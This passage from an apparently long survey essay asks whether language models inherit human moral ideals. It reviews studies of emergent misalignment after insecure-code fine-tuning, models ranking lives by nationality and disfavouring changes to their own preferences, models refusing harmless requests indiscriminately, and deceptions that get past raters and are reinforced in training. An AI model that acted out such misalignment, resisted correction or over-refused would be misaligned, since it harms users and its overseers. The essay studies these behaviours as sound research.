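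Post-training lowered the baseline's rate of misaligned answers by less than four percentage points, but the safety examples in this post-training mostly concerned toxic content and dangerous requests, while the questions concerned deception and power. The small drop therefore doesn't show that pretraining almost entirely determines a model's answers. OLMo-2 and OLMo-3, two open models of about the same size, gave misaligned answers only 13% to 14% of the time without any of the synthetic documents, so developers evidently have other ways of reaching a low rate.

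Tice and colleagues had the resources for only one training run per mixture, and they did not include the long reinforcement learning that large developers now use. Their models were also too weak to work as agents. The multiple-choice questions measure how a model predicts that an AI assistant would behave, and someone can predict good behaviour without being disposed to it. The gap between prediction and disposition may be smaller for a language model than for a person, because the model acts by predicting what the assistant does next. But choosing an answer is still very different from giving something up in the middle of a task.

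### How narrow training spreads

Emergent misalignment occurs when narrow training in bad conduct makes a model behave badly in unrelated areas. Jan Betley and colleagues reported it in 2025, and a version of their work appeared in *Nature* in 2026 as *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. They took safety-trained models and trained them further on answers containing insecure code. According to the summary in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the models then gave toxic and otherwise troubling answers to general prompts. The effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model for programming.

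Neither training on secure code nor training on insecure code presented as educational had this effect. The second control is more informative because the model still learned to write insecure code, and only the apparent reason for writing it had changed. A decent programmer is about as likely as a saboteur to write flawed code for a security class, so these examples are weak evidence of bad character. This result fits the persona selection model well.

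Another possible explanation is that narrow fine-tuning weakens a model's restraint rather than giving it a villain's character. The subtitle of *Re-Emergent Misalignment* suggests this by describing such fine-tuning as something that "erodes safety alignment". Tice and colleagues cite research in which models under further training slid back towards tendencies from pretraining. Erosion may well be part of the explanation, but on its own it does not explain why training on insecure code with an innocent purpose leaves the restraint in place.

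Tice and colleagues found that their good documents, which gave a model better expectations of AI, did not protect it against emergent misalignment. This need not be surprising. In the earlier example with invented numbers, a saboteur was five times as likely as a careless programmer to leave a security hole, so each hole multiplies the odds of sabotage over carelessness by five. If pretraining made a saboteur ten times less probable, two more examples would be enough to cancel that advantage, and fine-tuning sets contain hundreds or thousands.

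Changing what the bad examples imply works better as a defence. In inoculation prompting, developers explicitly ask for the bad behaviour during training, so the model is following instructions when it produces it. The model is then less likely to misbehave when nobody asks it to. The logic is the same as in the educational control.

Emergent misalignment shows that a model's good conduct can be fragile, which counts against relying on it, but doesn't settle whether the model had good ideals before the training. One could argue that it never had them, because few people would turn cruel after a month of writing bad code. But fine-tuning alters a model's parameters directly, so a closer human comparison might be a brain injury that leaves a kind person callous, and we don't usually say that such a person was never kind.

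### Training a model on a moral theory

In *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked whether good conduct generalizes in a model as bad conduct does. They started with Mistral-7B, an open model from 2023, and trained it to be helpful without teaching it to refuse anything. After this training, more than 90% of its answers on a safety benchmark were unsafe.

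They then wrote four constitutions, or lists of principles. The consequentialist constitution judges an act by its outcomes. The deontological one, based on Kant, forbids certain acts however much good they would do. The third draws on Aristotle's account of virtue. The fourth draws on his notorious account of agents who are subordinate by nature, and under it humans set the model's goals and the model obeys.

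The researchers trained each small model on answers rewritten in light of one constitution. For example, when a user asks whether morning or night is the better time to steal from a convenience store, the helpful model starts comparing customer traffic and security cameras. A much larger model then criticises this answer using the constitution and rewrites it. Each small model learned from 500 such examples and 500 ordinary helpful ones. The 500 rewritten examples covered many kinds of harm for the "broad" models, and only harassment or only illegal acts for the "narrow" ones. The researchers removed every harassment example that touched on weapons and every illegal-acts example that touched on misinformation, so they could test the models on subjects absent from their safety training.

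All the narrow models became much safer, both across the whole benchmark and on subjects they had not been trained on. Even for the model that improved least, the share of harmful answers was about 56 percentage points lower than for the starting model. Del Pinal and colleagues then tested whether the training had only taught the models to refuse more. They wrote 360 statements characteristic of different ethical outlooks and asked each model whether it would say them. One statement expresses a duty to follow certain moral rules without considering the consequences.

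The models' answers depended on the constitution used in training. Training on consequentialist refusals made the models agree more with utilitarian statements and less with deontological ones, and training on deontological refusals did the reverse. These opposite shifts appeared even in the narrow models, and would not have occurred if the models had only learned to be good in general. The evidence for the other two outlooks is weaker. The starting model already agreed with statements about virtue, so its agreement had little room to rise. The broad subordinate model hedged so much that it scored low on deference, although it explicitly disagreed with only 5% of the deferential statements.

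This is some of the best evidence that models acquire related dispositions together. In human writing, someone who refuses to help with harassment because of its effects is likely to hold certain views about rules and promises as well. A model that learns the refusal seems to pick up some of those views, presumably because pretraining had already connected them. However, if the rewritten refusals often mentioned duty, the model might have learned only to approve of sentences about duty. A better test would use cases in which moral theories recommend different acts. For example, researchers could give the model a task in which breaking a promise would do slightly more good than keeping it, and see whether it keeps the promise.

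The best constitution also depended on the training. Among the broad models, the virtuous one was safest and the subordinate one least safe, but among those trained only on harassment, the consequentialist one did best. Del Pinal and colleagues conclude that developers should test an outlook on new situations as well as familiar ones. They also warn that mixing examples from different outlooks could create an "ethical Frankenstein", whose conduct in new cases would be hard to predict. Ordinary post-training may already mix outlooks, since it pools the judgements of many people.

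Developers could also teach a model its principles before post-training begins. *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026), by Chloe Li and colleagues, examines whether this improves how later training generalises. Tice and colleagues' results make the idea plausible, because documents in the last 1% of pretraining had a lasting effect. But those documents mostly described what AI systems did in particular situations, and the stories built on a list of principles worked less well. Teaching a model a principle could have quite different effects from training it on examples of people or machines who follow that principle.

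Del Pinal and colleagues could give the same starting model any of several moral outlooks with a thousand examples. Human text had made all of these outlooks available, and the researchers chose which one the model would express. An outlook that is easy to instill and comes from outside could still be the model's own. A child born into a Quaker family might have had quite different ideals if soldiers had raised her, and we still call her adult ideals hers, partly because she can think over what her parents taught her and keep some of it while rejecting the rest. These experiments give the model no chance to do anything similar. They change the training and record the model's outputs, so they can show where a disposition came from and how far it spreads, but not whether the model holds an ideal as its own. They also can't establish moral competence, since a learned association with the word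 "duty" might produce the same answers as an understanding of duties.

### Preferences that nobody chose

In these experiments the researchers decided what to teach. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked instead for preferences that developers had not intended to train. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and repeatedly asked 23 models which of two events they would prefer. They presented each pair in both orders because a model may favour whichever option comes first.

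They then checked whether a single scale of value could account for the choices. In their statistical model, the value of an outcome $x$ varies from one occasion to the next around an average $\mu_x$ with variance $\sigma_x^2$. To predict a choice between $x$ and $y$, they divide the gap between the two averages by the combined spread:

$$z = \frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}.$$

The probability of choosing $x$ is then the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. This is 50% when the averages are equal and approaches 100% as $x$'s average rises further above the other's. No such scale could fit a model that preferred a parrot to a goldfish, a goldfish to a cat and a cat to a parrot. Larger models gave fewer of these circular answers, and in the largest the chance of finding one fell below 1%. Mazeika and colleagues could also predict an outcome's place on the scale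 from a model's internal activity.

Larger models' preferences resembled one another, even when the models came from different companies. The researchers suspect overlapping pretraining data is the reason. This fits the inheritance argument, but they did not vary the pretraining, and similar post-training might also have made the models converge.

Some of the preferences conflicted with moral ideals. GPT-4o's choices implied that one Japanese life was worth about ten American ones, and that its own wellbeing mattered more than a middle-class American's. The same model might deny ranking people by country if asked directly. If human text is the source, the model learned from it both the ideal that people have equal worth and a ranking that violates that ideal.

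How does anyone get a figure like ten to one from a list of choices? For each group $X$, the researchers fitted a curve giving the value of saving $N$ lives:

$$U_X(N) = a_X \ln N + b_X.$$

Here $a_X$ measures how strongly the model's choices respond to numbers. An exchange rate comes from finding the quantities at which two groups have equal value. When $a$ is the same for groups $X$ and $Y$, this gives

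$$\frac{N_X}{N_Y} = e^{(b_Y-b_X)/a}.$$

The exponential turns a moderate difference in $b$ into a large exchange rate, especially when $a$ is small. A rate of ten to one could therefore come from a strong national preference, or from a slight one in a model whose choices depend little on whether ten people or a hundred would live.

Mazeika and colleagues also asked models about futures in which their own preferences had reversed. Larger models ranked such futures lower, and the stronger the preference that would change, the lower the ranking. If Sekatskaya's pill argument is right, we would expect this of a system that has values. The researchers point out, however, that a model can rank a change low on a questionnaire without resisting it. They also showed that developers can alter the preferences. When they retrained a model to match the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly, its political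 bias fell, even in scenarios it had not been trained on.

### Whether these preferences guide conduct

Mazeika and colleagues checked that the rankings remained stable under translation, rewording and the addition of irrelevant text, but they did not vary the task the model was doing. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) gave five models similar choices while the models were writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, and compared the results with those from asking the question on its own. The broad ordering of outcomes remained, but finer rankings shifted, and the exchange rates between outcomes changed by a median factor of 2.47.

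Trhlik and colleagues also asked the models to compare countries on traits such as "better vibes". All five leaned more towards the Global South when writing a video script and more towards the Global North when answering the bare question. The bare question is therefore one more context, and doesn't reveal a true preference. People's choices also vary with the setting, so this doesn't show that models have no preferences. But a claim such as "GPT-4o values one Japanese life as much as ten American ones" should specify how the model was asked.

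Two papers add to the doubt. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked models how much a person would pay for various items, and found that no single scale of value could faithfully reproduce the answers. The models were judging other people's preferences, however. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) reviews earlier research in which the consistency of models' apparent values depended heavily on how researchers elicited them, and models' stated preferences often differed from their choices.

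The most direct challenge concerns motivation. A model might be expected to work harder for outcomes it prefers. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, first repeated the forced-choice method with seven models, and the fitted rankings predicted 94% of held-out choices. They then asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts and incident reports and to translate from Chinese, and told it that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its work won a competition. The outcome came from either the top or the bottom third of that model's own ranking. Three other models judged the work without knowing which third the outcome came from.

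Work done for a preferred outcome won 51.2% of the comparisons, which is indistinguishable from chance. Even the prospect of saving a thousand lives made no difference. The models could do better, since urging them to make an effort produced a win rate of 77%, and calling them "world-class" instead of "skilled" produced one of 61%.

The models could still have preferences that don't affect the quality of their work. A conscientious translator works equally carefully whichever charity will receive the prize money, even if she prefers one of them. Mazeika and colleagues also found some connection between models' rankings and their answers to open questions. When asked, for example, which painting they would save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-ranked option more than 60% of the time across such questions. But naming a favourite, unlike writing a better essay, is close to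 what the ranking already measures. Zhou and Ackerman did not test the most advanced models, and they acknowledge that preferences might show up in other kinds of work.

The models' work did get worse when winning would fund something harmful. Across the four tasks, this work won only 40.5% of comparisons with work done for no stated cause, and the drop was largest for grant abstracts. Zhou and Ackerman had removed outright refusals, but some of the drop may have been milder refusal. They had also picked harmful causes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid, whereas the preferences that did not affect the work were ones that nobody had chosen.

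## Tests of moral judgement: how complete the learning is

Del Pinal and colleagues were able to give a small model a Kantian or a consequentialist outlook with a thousand examples. Children take much longer to learn morality, and they learn much of it by dealing with other people. If writing leaves out something those dealings teach, a system trained on writing will have learned only part of morality.

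### What a child gets that a model does not

Infants who hit and bite their caregivers usually grow into children who condemn most violence, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Moral Development*. As they grow up, children are corrected by adults, see the faces of other children they have hurt, begin to feel guilty, and learn that people stop believing liars.

Parental correction has the clearest counterpart in training. When raters mark down a cruel answer, training makes such answers less likely. But parents often add a reason, such as "you made him cry", which covers cases that the scolding did not. A model given only a reward has to find the general rule itself. Training comes closer to parental correction when a model criticises and rewrites an answer using written principles, because the reasons can then shape the answers it learns from.

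Training has no close counterpart to facing someone you have hurt. A model is trained on far more accounts by injured people than any child hears, but they describe harm that someone else did. An agent that deletes a user's emails may receive her complaint, but what it learns lasts only for that conversation, unless the software saves notes. If the developers later train a new version of the model on such complaints, each will be one example among a great many.

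A penalty in training does only part of what guilt does. It makes the act less likely next time. Guilt also keeps a person's mind on the deed, pushes him to make amends, and hurts even when he is sure nobody will find out. Training penalises only what a rater or an automatic check catches. If a deception gets past both and earns a good score, training reinforces it.

Children also depend for years on people who remember how they behaved. When a boy lies about his homework, his parents doubt the next true story he tells. In a training episode, there is usually nobody who remembers the last one. Developers could probably change this by training models in groups whose members keep records of one another and refuse to deal with cheats. The models would then have a selfish reason to be trustworthy, as many children do at first.

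In *(Machine) Learning to Be Like Thee?*, Pérez Blázquez and Hipólito (2023) want developers to educate algorithms as adults educate children, instead of merely training them. Adults set children an example, choose their books, and keep some accurate material from them in case they copy it. Microsoft's chatbot Tay had no such protection, and in 2016 less than a day of abuse from Twitter users was enough to make it praise Hitler.

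Aydin, Cyron and colleagues (2025), in *From Model Training to Model Raising*, would have an existing model rewrite the pretraining text as the experience of a single "I". The new model would get *Moby Dick* through a narrator who says he is reading it today, rather than as bare text. It would learn about forestry from a kind grandfather who also talks about stewardship. Simple definitions of honesty would come first, historical cases of corruption later, and hard dilemmas in journalism and medicine last. Aydin and colleagues hope that if a model learns skills and values together, the values will be hard to remove afterwards.

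Neither proposal comes with an experiment, and Tice and colleagues' results are not very encouraging for either. Adding good examples only at the very end of pretraining worked almost as well as including them throughout, so starting from the first token may matter little. Training on bad examples from the start did not leave a model worse after post-training, and models learned much less from stories than from plain documents.

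Rewriting the text in the first person also does not supply what was missing. The text would describe a moral upbringing in more detail, but nobody would have been hurt or have lost a friend. In one of Aydin and colleagues' sample exchanges, the grandfather explains that people will be kind to you if you are kind to them, and the "I" agrees at once. This "I" has not hurt anyone and risks nothing by agreeing. The lesson is also more about what benefits you than about what is right.

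Still, a model might acquire moral judgement without the upbringing that gives it to people, and researchers can test whether it does.

### Right answers and right reasons

In 2026, researchers from Google DeepMind and several universities published *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* in *Nature*. According to UAB Reporter (2026), the news site of the University of Alabama at Birmingham, the paper's central distinction is between moral performance, which is giving the right answers, and moral competence, which is giving them for the right reasons. A pupil who has seen the answer key can get full marks in arithmetic without being able to add. The philosopher Joshua May, a co-author of the paper, thinks that researchers who credit models with moral expertise have assumed a capacity that nobody can yet test for.

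One obstacle is that the usual moral test questions are on the internet, along with what experts wrote about them, so models have in effect already seen the answers. The roadmap therefore calls for new questions on which guessing what the questioner wants to hear gives the wrong answer. Its example involves artificial insemination and a father who becomes his own half-brother, a situation presumably little discussed in training data.

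Another obstacle is brittleness. In one cited case, models gave "directly opposite answers to identical questions" depending on whether they had to pick from a list or reply briefly in their own words. So tests should present the same scenario in several wordings and formats.

Morality also depends on many features of a situation at once. Lying to your spouse is usually wrong but usually fine if you are planning a surprise party, and the day of the week makes no difference. One proposed test uses scenarios with replaceable parts, some morally relevant and some not. A competent system should adjust its verdict when the relevant parts change but not when the others do.

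The last obstacle is that moral standards vary between cultures, a problem that clever test questions cannot solve. The paper suggests that the world may need a joint effort to write tests for particular cultures. May does not believe that current systems have moral competence, though he thinks future ones might.

Brophy (2025), in *Black Box Deployed*, would drop the requirement that a system act for the right reasons. He assumes that language models have no moral understanding. On his view, a system is good enough to use if it reliably acts much as a moral person would, responds to the relevant facts, accepts correction, and gives explanations that people can assess. This is a sensible standard for deciding whether software may drive a bus, Brophy's own example. But the bus company cannot test every situation, so it needs some reason to expect good conduct in the others. May and his co-authors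 think competence is likely to be the best evidence for that. Brophy's standard also does not support the inheritance argument, because a system without any ideals could meet it.

### What most tests leave out

*Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveyed 69 papers that tested the moral competence of language models between 2020 and 2025. All but one asked the models for verdicts, and 52 compared these with a reference, such as the opinion of crowd workers or an expert. Only 33 asked the model to justify its verdict, and 27 assessed the quality of the reasoning. None investigated whether the justification had led to the verdict.

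Matching people's moral verdicts is a doubtful goal. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) compares it with predicting how people answer mathematics questions. A perfect predictor would repeat common errors, such as the belief that division always makes numbers smaller. Moral opinion has contained worse errors, and in a society that kept slaves, a model could have scored full marks by approving of slavery.

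Snoswell and colleagues would rather ask whether a model is reasonable. A reasonable agent gives verdicts within the range that reasonable people accept, and can support them with adequate reasons. It treats similar cases alike, and others can understand its mistakes.

They also object that researchers remove the irrelevant details from test cases before giving them to models. A typical case is only a few sentences long, and they estimate that preparing it this way is 99% of the work. Only one of the 69 papers gave models anything like a raw stream of information, in which they had to notice for themselves that a moral issue was at stake.

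### Scoring the reasoning

Kilov and colleagues tried to test that missing skill. They gave 12 published dilemmas to six language models and 22 members of the public. Each response had to identify which features of the case mattered, how much, and why, reach a conclusion, and name any further information that would help. Another 590 people read the responses in pairs and chose the better one on each of these points.

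A second experiment used 12 new cases that could not have been in the models' training data. The researchers removed morally loaded words and added irrelevant detail. They also collected answers from professional philosophers, and 586 people judged the answers.

To turn the choices into scores, the researchers used the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each participant $i$ a strength $\beta_i$ such that

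$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta_i-\beta_j)}}.$$

The strength of the public's answers is set at zero, so a model with $\beta = -0.35$ would beat the public's answer about 41% of the time. The table gives these win rates for the statistically significant scores on spotting the relevant features.

| Model | Published cases | New cases with irrelevant detail |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | no significant difference |
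| o1 | 56% | no significant difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | no significant difference | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 | no significant difference | no significant difference |

No model did significantly worse than the public on any question about the published cases. On the new cases, three of the six models did worse at spotting what mattered, and two of those three also did worse at weighing it. None differed significantly from the public at giving reasons or drawing conclusions. This is roughly what one would expect of systems that have read a lot of moral argument but have had little practice at noticing when it applies.

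The differences are modest, though, and irrelevant detail may not explain all of them. The new cases came with new answers from the public, and most of the second group of judges lived in Britain, whereas most of the first lived in the United States or Canada. The researchers had also picked the best of several human answers to each case, so the models were compared with answers better than an average person's.

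Philosophers did no better than the public on any question. Training in moral philosophy may not help with everyday cases, or the judges may not have recognised good moral reasoning, in which case the models' scores also mean less. Style may have swayed the judges. *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024), which reports an earlier experiment, found that people rated a model's moral evaluations above human ones but could still tell which were the machine's. Christian Terwiesch, who compared AI advice with that of the *New York Times*'s ethics columnist, thinks the appeal of such advice is hard to separate from its delivery, according to Scientific American.

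### Newer models

The six models date from early 2025 or before. The philosopher Seth Lazar, who worked on both *Discerning What Matters* and *Beyond Verdicts*, has since become much more optimistic. In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, he calls the set of 12 cases too small and questions how much weight judges' preferences deserve. His group has since generated over 4,000 cases and kept the best 1,000. They asked models to list the morally relevant features of each case, then added distractions, such as irrelevant detail or a surrounding chat transcript, and asked again. The two lists largely agreed, although the distractions completely disrupted the answers of a very small model with half a billion parameters.

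This is good evidence that irrelevant details no longer affect capable models' judgements much, at least in short texts. It is weaker evidence that the models identify the relevant details, because a model that missed the same one both times would also appear consistent. Lazar acknowledges that the test may be too easy to separate good models from better ones.

Lazar also disputes a less favourable result. For MoReBench, a test with 1,000 cases, philosophers wrote detailed criteria for a good analysis of each case, and the best models met about 60% to 70% of them by weight. Nobody had measured how people would score, so Lazar and his colleagues gave models the philosophers' instructions and asked them to write the criteria themselves. Scored the same way, the models reached up to 89%. Lazar concludes that competence in reasoning about a single written case is "either solved or solvable".

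That may well be right about written reasoning. But May would want to know whether the considerations a model lists are the ones that produce its verdict, and no list of criteria can show this. Lazar does not claim that one can. He distinguishes analytical competence, the ability to recognise and understand reasons, from practical competence, the disposition to act on them, and says his group has mostly studied the first.

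### One dilemma in two wordings

Kilov and colleagues cite work from 2022 in which researchers reversed models' moral verdicts by rewording a case without changing its moral content. Newer models are steadier, but the exchange rates that Trhlik and colleagues measured still varied with the kind of document a model was writing. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (2025), which uses dilemmas about self-driving cars with failed brakes, describes models' moral decisions as brittle and inconsistent. Snoswell and colleagues surveyed 69 papers, of which 45 looked at how a case's presentation affects the answer and 28 at whether models judge consistently.

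An invented case shows what such a test can detect.

In the first wording, Priya has promised to repay a colleague £200 on Friday. On Friday her sister asks to borrow the £200 for a weekend away. Should Priya repay her colleague that day?

In the second wording, Priya's sister would like to borrow £200 on Friday for a weekend away. Priya has the money, but she gave a colleague her word that she would pay back the £200 she owes him that day. May she lend it to her sister and let him wait?

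The order has changed, "gave her word" has replaced "promised", and the question is reversed. None of these changes matters morally, so a competent judge must give opposite answers to the two questions. Someone might answer yes and then no, or, if they think that family comes first, no and then yes.

A third version, worded like the first, adds a change that does matter. The colleague has sent a message that morning saying that next week will do, so Priya no longer has to pay him that day. The table shows how a competent judge who takes promises seriously would answer, next to two pattern-matchers. One tends to say no to any moral question, and the other says yes whenever a promise comes up.

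| Version | Competent judge | Tends to say no | Says yes to promises |
|---|---|---|---|
| First wording | Yes | No | Yes |
| Second wording | No | No | Yes |
| Colleague happy to wait | No | No | Yes |

The judge who tends to say no gets two of the three versions right without weighing anything, and the one who reacts to promises gets the first version right. Either could follow its answer with a decent paragraph about trust between colleagues. Only testing all three versions reveals both faults. The third is essential because a judge who held that people must always pay on the agreed day, whatever the creditor says, would get the first two right. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* found this fault in smaller models, which went on keeping promises after the people they had promised released them.

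### Saying and doing

A model that passed every test of this kind might still act wrongly while carrying out a task. Snoswell and colleagues think that current models' moral understanding far exceeds their moral behaviour, and cite research in which models trained to refuse harmful requests readily complied when run as browser agents. They do not quantify this gap, and few existing studies are designed to measure it. Of the 69 papers they reviewed, 66 used fixed cases and only two let a model act in a changing situation.

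In the games described earlier, models' moves often did not match their announcements. But the experimenters had written the announcements and invented the earlier rounds, so those results do not show whether a model's actions match its own moral judgement.

A direct measurement would test the model twice on each case. Researchers would first ask it whether an act is wrong, such as marking a safety check as done without running it. Later, in a separate session, they would give it a long task in which that act is the quickest way to finish. They would then calculate how many of the acts it had condemned the model committed, as a share of the total it had condemned. They would also need to check that the relevant facts were still in the context window, as Summer Yue's instruction probably was not.

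People usually fail to live up to their principles because they want something else, but a language model may fail because it doesn't apply in one setting what it learned in another. A question about ethics resembles the advice columns and philosophy essays in its training text, while the middle of a programming task resembles other programming tasks, where training rewarded it for getting the tests to pass.

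Lazar describes the opposite failure, where models are too obedient. His group wrote requests for help getting round unjust, absurd or illegitimate rules, where helping would harm nobody, and added control cases in which refusing was clearly justified. OpenAI's GPT models refused at nearly the same high rate whatever the rule. xAI's Grok was equally undiscriminating, but it helped with many obviously harmful requests. Claude and Gemini were noticeably better at telling the cases apart. Lazar attributes the blind refusals to post-training rather than an inability to see what is wrong with a rule.

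If so, these models have learned something like the morality of a young child who thinks rules must be followed because they are rules. Children grow out of this partly by arguing with the adults who made the rules. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that each generation's young people develop moral views that challenge their elders'. A system that had fully acquired human ideals would have learned to criticise rules as well as follow them.

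### Cases unlike the training data

Machine-learning systems tend to do worse on inputs that differ from their training data. To see whether this holds for values, Lazar and two colleagues started from the statements that Mazeika and colleagues had used in their forced choices. They picked 100 that contained a quantity and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. In an invented example, a charity brings clean water to one village, then to two, and so on up to seven.

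They set each version against 30 other statements, 20 times per pairing, and recorded how often it won. If $w_k$ is the win rate of version $k$ against some fixed alternative, such as the reopening of a museum, a coherent set of values requires

$$w_1 \le w_2 \le \dots \le w_7.$$

A model that prefers water for three villages to the museum, but the museum to water for five, is inconsistent regardless of how much the museum is worth. When asked directly, the models put the versions in the expected order about 97% of the time, but the best of them scored only 70% to 80% for coherence in their choices. GLM 4.5 Base, which had only pretraining, scored 10%.

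Chance could explain some of the shortfall. Suppose a model's true win rates for two neighbouring versions are 45% and 55%. With 20 choices for each, the worse version will win more often about one time in five. Near-ties like this may be common in a ladder of seven steps, so a score below 100% does not always mean incoherent values.

The models were more coherent about matters close to their alignment training than about matters far from it, a pattern that chance does not so easily explain. Lazar suspects that post-training gives the assistant persona settled preferences on matters close to the training examples, and that on matters further from them the model falls back on the mix of personas it had before. He has not yet tested this. If he is right, the persona selection model is a worse guide to unfamiliar situations than its supporters hope, and an agent would be least likely to keep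 its ideals in situations its training did not anticipate.

### Whether people do any better

One reply to all this is that people have the same faults. In 1981 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. 72% chose the safe option when it was described as saving 200 people for certain, but 22% chose it when it was described as letting 400 die. People also break promises they believe they ought to keep, and nobody concludes from this that people lack moral competence.

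Comparisons with people only partly support this. On Kilov and colleagues' new cases, three models did worse than the human answers at spotting what mattered, and three did about as well. The human answers were hand-picked. Lazar also cites a 2025 paper by Cheung, Maier and Lieder, *Large Language Models Show Amplified Cognitive Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, in which the models had human faults in an exaggerated form. Several other tests have no human score. Lazar gives none for the ladders, so most people might do better or worse than 70% to 80%.

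Even where machines and people have the same faults, their circumstances differ. Lazar points out that people's incoherence does limited damage because other things constrain their conduct, such as institutions that hold them to account, neighbours who object, and ordinary human psychology. People also make different mistakes, so one person may catch what another missed, whereas copies of one model are likely to share its mistakes. It is a separate question whether a fault that sometimes excuses a person would also excuse a machine.

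People can also address an inconsistency once they see it. Someone shown her two answers about the disease will probably feel that she has to change one of them or explain the difference. Lazar, too, takes coherence to mean adjusting judgements to one another over time, more than never contradicting oneself. Researchers could test models for this by showing them their own conflicting verdicts and asking them to resolve the conflict. Since many models give way when a user objects, the test would need a control in which the experimenter claims that two consistent verdicts conflict. A competent judge would revise the conflicting verdicts and keep the consistent ones.

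## Studies of text and opinion: whose norms are learned when people disagree

A model that contradicts itself may have learned accurately from people who disagree with one another. Families in Lagos often give a daughter different advice about work and marriage than families in Los Angeles do. Many people cheat even though most condemn cheating. A person who values both honesty and kindness has to choose between them when a friend asks what she thought of his novel and she disliked it. If AI systems take on human ideals, defenders of the inheritance argument need to explain which ones.

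### Differences between cultures

In 2021, Johnson, Dias Duran and colleagues tested an early version of GPT-3, OpenAI's predecessor to ChatGPT, and they report the results in *The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent* (2026). The model had had little post-training, and about 93% of its training text was in English. The researchers asked it to summarise short texts, many of which expressed values unlike those most common in the United States. One text came from an Australian firearms law that treats gun ownership as a privilege, subordinate to public safety. Four of the six summaries kept that idea, and one blamed the Greens party. The last predicted the confiscation of all firearms and urged Australians to tell their representatives to vote against the bill.

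Summaries of other texts were less faithful. Only three of nine summaries preserved the point of a passage in which Simone de Beauvoir mocks men who want a woman to resist before she submits. One turned it into a claim that women are attracted to dangerous men. Six of 20 summaries of Angela Merkel's speech on Germany's duty to refugees were faithful, and one presented her as calling for limits on immigration. Summaries of United Nations and UNESCO documents preserved the original values better, perhaps because many countries had already agreed on the wording.

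Johnson and colleagues chose texts to challenge the model and call their examples illustrative, so the counts don't measure how often such drift occurred in ordinary use. GPT-3 also handled irony poorly, and its ability in languages other than English varied. But poor comprehension alone hardly explains why it turned an Australian law into an American-style campaign letter.

Later researchers gave models the same questions that surveys put to people. The World Values Survey asks people in many countries about topics such as religion, divorce and trust. The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel used the answers to draw a map with two scales, one running from survival to self-expression and the other from traditional to secular values. In 2024, Tao and colleagues placed five GPT models on this map, and all five landed near English-speaking and Protestant European countries.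 *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that giving the later versions a nationality improved the match for 71% to 81% of countries but did not remove the Western lean.

Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, repeated the test with 12 models, including several from China. Two refused too many questions to have a place on the map, and the other ten all landed in its self-expressive half. The researchers then checked how far anyone can trust a particular model's position. For each model $m$ and question $q$ they calculated a noise-to-signal ratio:

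$$\text{NSR}(m,q)=\frac{\sigma_{\text{seed}}(m,q)+\sigma_{\text{prompt}}(m,q)}{\sigma_{\text{culture}}(q)}.$$

Here $\sigma_{\text{seed}}$ is the spread of a model's answers when the same prompt is repeated, $\sigma_{\text{prompt}}$ is the spread across 30 wordings of the instructions, and $\sigma_{\text{culture}}$ is the spread between different models' average answers. The ratio exceeded 1 in 49 of 117 cases. Changing only the tone of the instructions moved one model by 2.4 units on the map, a distance comparable to that between actual countries.

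However, the denominator measures how much the models differ from one another. If every model gave nearly the same Western answer, the ratio would be high no matter how far that answer was from the Nigerian average. The result is therefore a good reason to doubt that one model's answers are more Swedish than another's, but a weaker reason to doubt that the models share a Western lean.

The lean also appears in the advice models give. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, put ten personal dilemmas to Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on behalf of users from ten countries, including one about an arranged marriage and one about whether to report a family member. Two other language models rated each of the 840 answers from 1 for collectivist to 5 for individualist. On average, the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than the views people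 in those countries reported in the World Values Survey. The gap was 1.85 points for Nigeria, but for Japan the advice was 0.43 points less individualist than the survey responses. The models leaned furthest towards individualism on marriage and women's careers. On whether to challenge a manager, the models were slightly more deferential than expected from the survey.

Jeripity Venkata calculates the average gap by subtracting, for example, a country's average view of divorce from a rating of how individualist a piece of advice sounds, but a 3 may not mean the same on both scales. Differences between topics and countries are somewhat more informative. Jeripity Venkata thinks the Japanese result reflects an outdated stereotype of Japan, which is plausible because *Measuring the Machine* (2026) notes that earlier attempts to prompt a model with a culture often added stereotypes. But the result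 could also arise if the advice varied little from country to country, since it would then tend to be too individualist for Nigeria and not individualist enough for Japan.

It is also unclear whether advice should match the local average. A Nigerian woman who asks whether to keep her job after she marries may already know what most of her relatives think. The study provides evidence about whose norms the models express, but little about whether their advice is good.

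Models do learn that norms differ between societies. *The Culture Within* (2026) compared models' internal representations of 43 countries with the World Values Survey, and found that people in countries a model represents as similar tend to report similar values. These representations matched the survey at least as well as geographical distance did. A model can therefore learn the norms of many societies and still answer from a Western standpoint unless someone asks it not to.

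### What people do and what they approve of

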